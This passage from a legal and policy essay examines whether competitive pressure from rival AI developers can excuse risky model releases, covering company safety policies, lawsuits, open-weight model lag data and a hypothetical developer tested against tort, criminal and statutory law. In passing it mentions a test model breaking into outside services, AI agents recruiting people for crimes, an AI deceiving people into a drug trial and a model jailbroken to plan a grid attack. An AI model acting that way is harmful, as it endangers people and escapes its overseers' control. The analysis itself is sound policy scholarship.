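The reasoning is that if a would-be poisoner can already get instructions from the rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to give them. This is a replacement argument, but it is more careful than most because OpenAI has to confirm that its rival has already acted, whereas the mining companies in the coal cases predicted what other mines would do. OpenAI still has to predict how users will behave. If the rival's model is expensive, less capable or hard to obtain, some people who would have misused OpenAI's model will not switch, and weakening OpenAI's safeguards will add to the danger.

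OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety", and it does prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But suppose three developers block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. If all of them adopted OpenAI's clause, the first two could lower their safeguards to anything above 80%, provided they judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. The least careful developer would then largely determine how careful the others had to be. The first condition might prevent this, but each company would decide for itself whether it had met that condition.

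Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions do not apply to that assessment.

OpenAI put the clause more simply in its public summary, writing that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism, and asked Max Tegmark for comment. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

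### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic used to make a stronger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its safety policy, from 2023, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, although Anthropic reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

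Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. The company separates the precautions it expects to take whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the more ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed similar concerns.

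Anthropic's explanation is a worse-replacement argument. The company reasons that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so if a careful one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of a prediction about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted.

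The new policy does include some commitments to delay, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
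| A competitor has a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Suppose instead that Anthropic has three close competitors, two careful and one careless. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because it requires strong evidence about all the competitors. Anthropic could still choose to delay, but it has not promised to. One careless company is enough to release it from the second commitment, and an industry with several leading developers could easily include one.

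Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. The version that took effect in July 2026 gives the same explanation and keeps the appendix on competitors.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. As a first step, he announced several measures Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

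Anthropic decided to postpone pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better security for the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

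The six-week delay makes it harder for Anthropic to say that competition leaves it no choice at all. But it does not show that a company could delay for a year, and Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons, of which only the first depends on rivals: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

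Amodei also objects to the idea that Anthropic is hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He prefers to describe a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. According to Amodei, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits.

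Amodei claims that the whole industry is safer because Anthropic exists, which is different from saying that a rival would do the same thing. Testing his claim would require comparing the good practices that rivals copied from Anthropic with the speed that Anthropic added to the race by competing. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on the others but also accelerates the field. His evidence about recruits bears only on the copied practices.

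### What critics say

A group of prominent critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement* twelve days before Amodei announced the delay and one day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. They wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and using safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless.

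The criticism about branding is a problem for a company making the worse-replacement argument, which depends on the company being more careful than the alternative. If Anthropic is about as careful as its rivals, it can make only the plain replacement argument. The February policy gives a clear basis for the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The word "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic published the new policy with an explanation of the changes.

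*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. They include the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster. People who disagree so deeply about the danger probably also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped, which the short statement does not discuss.

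Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland would have American companies resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland therefore accepts that a dangerous rival could be a reason to build AI, but only after an attempt to remove the rivalry. Amodei has also called for coordination with China, though he would not pause first.

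Other critics focus on how little Anthropic has given up. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the waits would total 84 days.

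Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The claim also matters to the racing argument, because if building AI carefully still carries a high risk of disaster, being more careful than a rival is a weak reason to build it.

### How rivalry enters lawsuits

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-4o model. The parents allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to put it one day before a Google event. They say OpenAI therefore squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

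The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* use the race as evidence against the company, much as Richard Grimshaw's lawyers used Ford's hurry to build the Pinto. The allegation has some support from a July 2024 Washington Post report that some OpenAI employees felt under pressure to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet its launch date. Those tests mainly covered catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, so the report does not establish that longer testing would have changed how the model talked to a suicidal teenager.

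OpenAI does not argue that competition from Google forced it to act as it did. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, denies causing Adam's death, and argues that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Pleading pressure from Google would fit poorly with this defence, because it would suggest that OpenAI had done something that needed an excuse.

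In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including a negligence claim over the death of a fifteen-year-old. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

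On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share large identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. In November the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the first group of "loss-of-control" lawsuits against AI companies.

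Rivals' conduct came up more directly in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had downloaded many of the books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works. In an internal email that became public during the case, a Meta product director described LibGen as essential for matching the best models. The director added that, according to word of mouth, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were using it.

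Meta's internal reasons for using the books included a belief about rivals, but that belief did not decide the case. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim because the authors had not produced enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He also said that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

Meta's lawyers came closest to a racing argument when they said that the public interest would suffer if Meta and other AI developers had to pay for the text they trained on. Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He wrote that if the books were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them. That answer does not cover developers beyond the court's reach, who might train on the same books without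 paying.

Opponents of the AI race have also tried to use it as a legal defence. Members of a group called Stop AI repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and prosecutors charged several of them. They planned to plead necessity, arguing that OpenAI was helping to build something that could cause human extinction. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to hand Altman a subpoena to testify. No jury had heard the defence by then. A prosecutor could use the replacement argument against the protesters, by saying that briefly blocking one company's entrance would not stop its rivals.

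### How soon a rival would catch up

The best public evidence of how fast rivals catch up concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often after removing the safeguards.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with the best proprietary models using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

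The lag depends on the measurement date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed after the release. Earlier open-weight models were about two to six months behind at launch.

The gap between open and closed models also depends on the ability measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a separate cybersecurity index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models would take about 4.4 months to gain such a lead.

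| Source | What the measure compares | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Suppose a company releases a model in January and a criminal uses it in March to break into a hospital's computers. If open-weight models are six months behind on hacking, the criminal could not have downloaded an equally capable one until July. The company would have a better argument if the attack had happened in September. The company might also point to another closed model that was available in March, but the criminal would have had to get past that model's safeguards.

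These lags are limited evidence of what a rival would have done, for two reasons. Companies may reach a given score privately before they release anything, as Raschka notes, so a rival could be closer than its public models suggest. More importantly, he measured how far followers trailed while the leaders kept going. Followers learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the output of the leaders' models. If a leading company had stopped, its followers might have taken longer than 93 days to reach the same point, and the index does not measure how much longer.

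The AI Futures Project tried to estimate the effect of a slowdown more directly, using a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate covers a case in which Anthropic postpones one large training run but continues the rest of its research, so the work that leads to more capable models hardly stops. It therefore does not show that a pause is pointless because rivals fill the gap, and it does not cover a company pausing all its research for six weeks. The estimate is also compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time in the race, since a company could lose its lead over competitors through a delay that barely changes when dangerous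 AI arrives.

The same model gives larger effects for other measures. According to Lifland, if developers kept to the 14-day waiting period throughout the rapid phase of AI progress, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the longer estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

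Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the group's model to superintelligence instead and found that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. Because these figures come from the same model, they don't independently confirm the group's results. The waits achieve so little, they explain, because a company waiting to use its newest model for research keeps using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

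## Testing the racing argument against each legal doctrine

Courts have rarely heard the racing argument, so the best way to test it is on a hypothetical developer. In March, a company called Calder finishes a powerful model. Its testers find that a persistent user can get past the safeguards and have the model plan an attack on a power grid. The engineers want three months to fix this. A less careful rival, Dunn, will release a similar model in May.

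Calder's risk team estimates a 1% chance that the unfixed model will enable an attack that does $20 billion of harm, counting deaths. The team estimates a 3% chance of the same harm from Dunn's model. Calder releases in March without the fix, and Dunn releases in May anyway. In August an attacker uses Calder's model to black out a city during a heatwave, and 200 people die. Their families sue, and a prosecutor considers charges.

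### When releasing first lowers the total risk

Calder's most ambitious argument is that by releasing early it made a disaster less likely overall. If Calder had stayed out of the market, the risk would have been Dunn's 3%. If Calder's release had stopped Dunn's, the risk would have been 1%. When both companies release, the risks add up to 4%. (If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is slightly lower, at 3.97%.)

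Let q be the chance that Calder's release stops Dunn's. Then

total risk = 1% + (1 − q) × 3%.

This is lower than 3% only if q is more than one in three.

| Chance that Calder's release stops Dunn's | Total risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | $800 million |
| 20% | 3.4% | $680 million |
| One in three | 3% | $600 million |
| 50% | 2.5% | $500 million |
| 100% | 1% | $200 million |

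The argument is serious in its strongest form. If releasing the flawed model had an even chance of stopping Dunn, it would reduce expected harm by $100 million compared with never releasing a model.

However, the result is sensitive to the estimates. The chance of stopping Dunn has to exceed Calder's risk divided by Dunn's. If Calder's model carried a 2% risk, that chance would have to be more than two in three. Calder's release might also make Dunn hurry. If that raised the risk from Dunn's model to 4%, Calder would need a more than 50% chance of stopping it.

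Dunn also has little apparent reason to cancel. It has already paid to train its model, and a competitor's launch is usually a reason to release sooner. The customers who matter are the few who want to attack something, and they would tend to prefer the model with weaker safeguards, which weakens any argument by Calder that it only had to take Dunn's customers.

Calder could also have reduced the danger from Dunn in other ways. Suppose it could have cut Dunn's risk to 1% by sharing its safeguards or warning the government. If Calder had done that and stayed out of the market, the total risk would have been 1%. Releasing the flawed model could have matched that only if the release was certain to stop Dunn.

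### Breach, and whether a release can itself be negligent

The families will say that Calder should have waited until June. If the fix would have cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%, waiting would have reduced the expected harm from Calder's model by $160 million. Under the Hand formula, Calder should have waited if the delay would have cost less than that.

Sales lost to Dunn are a weak answer, because most of that money would have gone to another company. Losses to other people are a better answer. If ten million people would have used the new model during those three months, the delay would have cost too much if they had lost more than $16 each on average. That figure is not absurd, but Calder might struggle to prove it because those people could have kept using older models in the meantime.

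Negligence law can also count benefits to people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can find weaknesses in software. Releasing it may help defenders more than attackers, and this is more likely once many dangerous models are available. Calder could therefore make a public-interest version of the racing argument, that power companies needed its model in March to repair their systems before attackers got Dunn's in May.

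Calder could have given the model only to the power companies. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic released one powerful model first to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure. Calder would have to explain why it did not do the same.

Calder might then try to count the harm it hoped to prevent at Dunn. Dunn's model has an expected harm of $600 million, so a 50% chance of stopping it is worth $300 million, more than the $160 million that waiting would have saved. On these figures, any chance above about 27% would be enough. The threshold is below one in three because the alternative is now a safer June release that would still carry some risk.

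It is unclear whether a court would accept this calculation. Ramakrishnan's examples are benefits the model itself provides, such as medical diagnoses or better computer security. Preventing a rival's carelessness is a more unusual benefit, and a judge might reasonably worry that every developer would claim it. Even if the jury heard the argument, Calder would need evidence from before the launch that releasing its model was likely to stop Dunn's release. Calder would probably lose on breach, given the known flaw, the available fix and the option of a limited release.

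Calder could not rely on Dunn's lower standards either, because a court can find a whole industry careless, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, could therefore carry legal weight. Calder's failure to follow such a standard could count against the company even if none of its rivals followed the standard either.

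The families' case is harder if nobody knew how to fix the flaw. The families would then have to show that Calder was careless to release the model at all, and legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law can apply to that decision.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that a court hearing a negligence case usually can't consider whether an activity was worth its risks. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, so a developer that took all the standard precautions would escape liability even if those precautions were known to be inadequate. He therefore favours strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however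 careful it was. In a 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, he says that some failures come from behaviour "that current science cannot predict or prevent", so a court can't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be a failure of care. He accepts that a court would not blame a driver for choosing a longer, prettier route, but he thinks this is because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, whereas it has not similarly accepted the risks of releasing dangerous AI. He relies on Lord Reid's remark about cricket in *Bolton v. Stone* and on *Lance*, the Pennsylvania case about a diet drug.

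Ramakrishnan also looked for cases in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. He thinks the first defence would invite punitive damages, because the developer would be admitting that it released a model it could not control.

Ramakrishnan seems right that courts can find a release negligent, but it is less certain how often they would. *Lance* concerned a drug that allegedly nobody should have taken, while Calder's model is useful to millions of people. The Restatement (Third) also lets judges find no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent, and Ramakrishnan himself wants judges to screen some claims about AI misuse quite strictly.

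The choice between the two positions matters for the racing argument. If the families can argue that Calder should never have released the model, Calder can respond by citing everything the release did for other people, including its supposed effect on Dunn. Under strict liability, the court would not weigh any of this because it would not have to decide whether the release was reasonable.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that if AI helps people who don't pay for it, governments should reward developers with grants, tax credits or prizes rather than let them leave their victims uncompensated. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not fix the developer's incentives in particular cases. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would make its model refuse too many ordinary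 questions, however large its grant.

### Strict liability and "common usage"

The families might also argue that strict liability already applies, because the law imposes it on "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under § 20 of the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage.

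In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the law should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity. He wrote after OpenAI tested a model with few safeguards and it broke into at least four outside services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of the breaches. Porcaro argues that no precaution can fully remove such risks, though he concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data. That limit would not be a problem in Calder's case, which involves deaths.

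Under the second condition, a developer's strict liability can oddly depend on what its rivals do. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier AI might qualify as abnormally dangerous partly because only a few companies developed it. But Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including foreign ones, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Calder could then escape strict liability partly because Dunn and others had built similar models, without having to prove that any of them would have caused this disaster.

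The families could answer that using AI is common but training a frontier model is not. This is a decent argument, since very few companies can afford to train one. But the Restatement's commentary treats transmitting electricity as common usage, even though few companies do it, because the wires reach nearly everybody's home. A court could say something similar about a model with millions of users.

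Another obstacle is that courts have generally applied this form of strict liability to users of dangerous things rather than sellers. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply it to a gun manufacturer because the danger came from improper use of the gun. Calder could likewise argue that the danger came from the attacker's improper use of its model. A judge would probably reject strict liability on this ground without considering whether the activity was in common usage.

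A legislature could remove both obstacles. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that kill at least 100 people. The summary lists no exception for a developer with careless rivals. The blackout would qualify, and Calder's reasons for releasing in March would not affect its liability. The families would still have to show that Calder's model caused the deaths, so Calder could still raise the replacement argument on causation.

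Ramakrishnan objects to a special rule for dangerous capabilities because it is hard to say which capabilities count as dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is obviously dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software helps both attackers and defenders. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, products liability and strict liability should each govern different kinds of AI harm, a position between Ramakrishnan's and Weil's.

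Weil acknowledges that strict liability might also encourage developers to move abroad, and suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. A treaty that let American families collect from a Chinese developer would weaken the complaint that only the careful company pays, though Weil doubts that one between the United States and China is feasible.

### Whether the risk was "unjustifiable"

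A prosecutor might charge Calder's executives with manslaughter or with recklessly endangering the people of the city. Either charge would require proof that they consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The worse-replacement argument is most likely to succeed here, because the prosecution must disprove the justification beyond reasonable doubt.

Under the Model Penal Code, the jury considers the circumstances known to the executives when they acted, so they would not have to show that they reduced the total risk. Suppose a memo from February sets out the 1% and 3% estimates, specific reasons to think Dunn would cancel, and the reasons a warning to the government would not work. Jurors who thought the plan unwise could still doubt that it was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would have done.

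Schlegelberger's conviction is a weak precedent against them, because he had deliberately taken part in persecution rather than taken a risk.

The same facts would look much worse if the executives had written only about beating Dunn to market. The parents in *Raine*, a civil case, use OpenAI's alleged hurry to release GPT-4o against it in this way. An acquittal seems more likely than a conviction if the jury sees the careful memo. Without it, the prosecution would have a credible case, though jurors might still disagree about whether a 1% risk was "substantial".

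Legislatures could also create offences to which the racing argument would be no defence. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) worries that nobody might be responsible when AI agents hire people online to carry out parts of a crime, because those people may not know what they are helping with and the agent cannot have a guilty mind. Among other reforms, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. A developer charged with such an offence could not avoid liability by showing that it took the risk for a good reason.

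### Causation when similar models are available

By August the attacker could also have used Dunn's model, so Calder can make the plain replacement argument about a product that existed. If the attack had come in April, Calder would have had to find some other model that could do the same job.

The court would imagine that Calder had acted carefully by releasing the fixed model in June, then decide whether the attacker would have switched to Dunn's model and succeeded. Calder would want evidence about this attacker, such as an account with Dunn, and a demonstration that Dunn's model could plan the same attack. Showing that similar models were generally available would not be enough, just as it was not enough in *Holcombe* that guns were easy to find in Texas.

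Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a case in which causation is easy to prove. A criminal uses an AI system to build a computer worm and could not have built it without that system, or with a version that had reasonable safeguards. As comparable models spread, fewer victims will be able to show that the criminal needed one particular system. Each new careless release lets earlier developers point to another product the criminal could have used, even though the release makes the public less safe.

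The families could respond, as the patient did in *Wright*, that they would have had a claim against Dunn if the attacker had used Dunn's model. An American court might not accept this, because Dunn had released its model and only the attacker's choice to use it is hypothetical.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts often relax the requirements for proving causation when there is strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a court could infer that the negligence caused it. Calder's engineers had warned about attacks on power grids, and one followed. This could be enough to get the families' case to a jury, though evidence about Dunn could still persuade the jury to reject it.

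If the attacker used an open-weight model, the families might also be unable to prove which model it was. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record what users ask it to do, but it can't record what they ask a copy they have downloaded. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to release the weights, which is the more dangerous choice.

Courts have occasionally divided damages among manufacturers when no one could tell which of them made the harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not say which company had made it, and California's highest court held each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share. The manufacturers' pills were much the same, but Calder's and Dunn's models are not equally dangerous. Dividing the damages by risk instead would make Calder pay a quarter and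 Dunn three quarters. This would considerably extend *Sindell*, and it would be unnecessary if records showed that the attacker used Calder's model.

Calder's evidence on causation would also undermine its other argument, that releasing its model was a reasonable way to keep Dunn's off the market. The attacker could have used Dunn's model in August only because Calder's release had failed to do that. Calder could still say that its plan looked sensible in March, but it would also be telling the jury that it should not pay because the model it had tried to keep off the market was available anyway.

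The civil case would depend heavily on what is known about the attacker. If there is little evidence that he would have switched, the families would probably win. In a manslaughter trial, the prosecution would have to prove causation beyond reasonable doubt, and Dunn's model might well create that doubt. A charge of reckless endangerment would avoid this problem because it does not require a death.

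Weil describes the reverse situation, in which a company releases an open-weight model that helps others catch up, and a leading developer responds by rushing out a system that hurts somebody. He thinks it would be implausible to hold the first company liable. If Calder is not liable for making a rival more careless, there seems little reason to count its hope of making a rival stop in its favor.

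### Necessity, duress and sentence

Suppose a state had made it a crime to release a powerful model before an independent test was complete, and Calder had broken that law. The strongest necessity plea would again be that Calder's replacement would have been worse. The one-in-three calculation would help with the comparison of harms, since it sets one possible disaster against another rather than profits against lives.

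Calder would probably still fail on the other conditions. Dunn's launch was two months away and any disaster was uncertain, so the harm was not imminent. Calder could have warned the government or given its evidence to the independent testers. The legislature had also decided that companies should wait for the test, presumably knowing that some rivals would not.

Calder could also lose the defence through a mistake about Dunn. Suppose Calder estimated a 50% chance of stopping Dunn, when a careful analyst would have said 10%. Calder believed it was reducing the total risk from 3% to 2.5%, but was increasing it to 3.7%. If the mistake was negligent, § 3.02(2) of the Model Penal Code would rule out the defence for a negligence offence.

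Calder would have a better plea if it gave the untested model only to engineers fighting an attack already under way, as with the battery company's emergency delivery to a hospital. The attack would not justify releasing the model to the public.

Calder's executives could base a claim of duress only on competitive pressure, and it would almost certainly fail before reaching a jury because Dunn threatened nobody with violence. They might have a case if a government had ordered them to release the model under threat of imprisonment, provided they had not asked for the order themselves.

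Calder could raise all three arguments at sentencing. Its best evidence would be the February memo, because a sincere and careful attempt to reduce the total danger makes the executives less blameworthy even if it was unlawful. A judge might give them some credit for that. Evidence that Calder would have lost $400 million in sales by waiting is more likely to hurt its case.

Weil wants courts to use punitive damages in a new way. No company can pay for a large enough catastrophe, so he would make developers pay for the risk of one when their systems cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people, that would give each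 another $20 million.

Weil's calculation counts only the risk from the developer's own system. Calder would want to subtract the risk it hoped to prevent at Dunn. With a 50% chance of stopping Dunn, it could claim that it reduced the total risk compared with staying out of the market, and so owes no punitive damages. A court that allowed this would let developers cancel a large penalty with a prediction about a rival, which would defeat much of the purpose of Weil's proposal. Weil acknowledges that existing law is an obstacle to the proposal, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards many times larger than the compensation.

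### What the new AI statutes do with rivals

The replacement argument has a small role under California's SB 53, but it doesn't extend to rival models. A California Assembly committee's analysis explains that the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If Calder's model gives out dangerous information, Calder could rely on the fact that a public textbook contains it, but not on the fact that Dunn's model would also provide it.

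It is sensible not to count rival models, because otherwise the first careless release of dangerous information would exempt everyone who released it afterwards. *California SB 53* (2025) recognises in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may also become dangerous, and that additional legislation may therefore be needed. It does not suggest relaxing the rules for the leading companies.

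A rival's conduct can still matter indirectly. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the content to them. OpenAI's framework has a clause on less careful rivals, and if OpenAI met the clause's conditions, it could weaken a safeguard without breaking the framework. Calder could write a similar clause, but it would not have helped in March, when Dunn had not yet released anything. Nor would the clause bind a court deciding whether Calder had been negligent towards the families.

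New York's law takes much the same approach. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law will require large developers to establish and publish safety protocols from 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced the legislature's original version, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that version, a developer might have argued that a risk was reasonable because a rival's was worse. The findings in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* call for "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, so a developer has little reason to think that a careless rival lowers the standard.

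Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could examine what evidence a company had before it relied on a clause about its rivals, which would make the clause harder to abuse.

European law takes account of rivals mainly when it decides which models to regulate. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so progress by rivals could eventually leave an older model outside the category, but this would not help Calder, whose new model is at the frontier.

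The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, also lets a company skip some outside evaluation if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptably safe. A rival's safe model might therefore save Calder some work, if Calder knew enough about it to make the comparison, but Dunn's dangerous model would not.

### If the government ordered the release

Calder would be in a stronger position if the US government had wanted the model released because a foreign rival was close behind. General encouragement from officials did not excuse the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* and would not be enough here, but a formal order or contract might be.

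The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts needed for national defence. Section 707 protects a company from liability for acts that result from complying with such an order. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this to a manufacturer that had delivered airliners late because military work came first. It is less clear that the section would protect a developer whose model helped kill people, especially if the order left the developer free to fix the safeguards.

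A military contract could also give Calder the government contractor defence, if officials had approved the model's design in reasonable detail and Calder had told them about the flaw. But the defence would cover the model Calder supplied to the military. The attacker in August used the version Calder released to the public, so Calder would need to show that the government had chosen that release too.

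SB 53 separately excludes risks from the federal government's own lawful activity. If the government took over and ran the model, the state law would cover little of the danger, and the families might have nobody to sue. Weil notes that sovereign immunity generally protects governments from liability, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the threat of paying damages.
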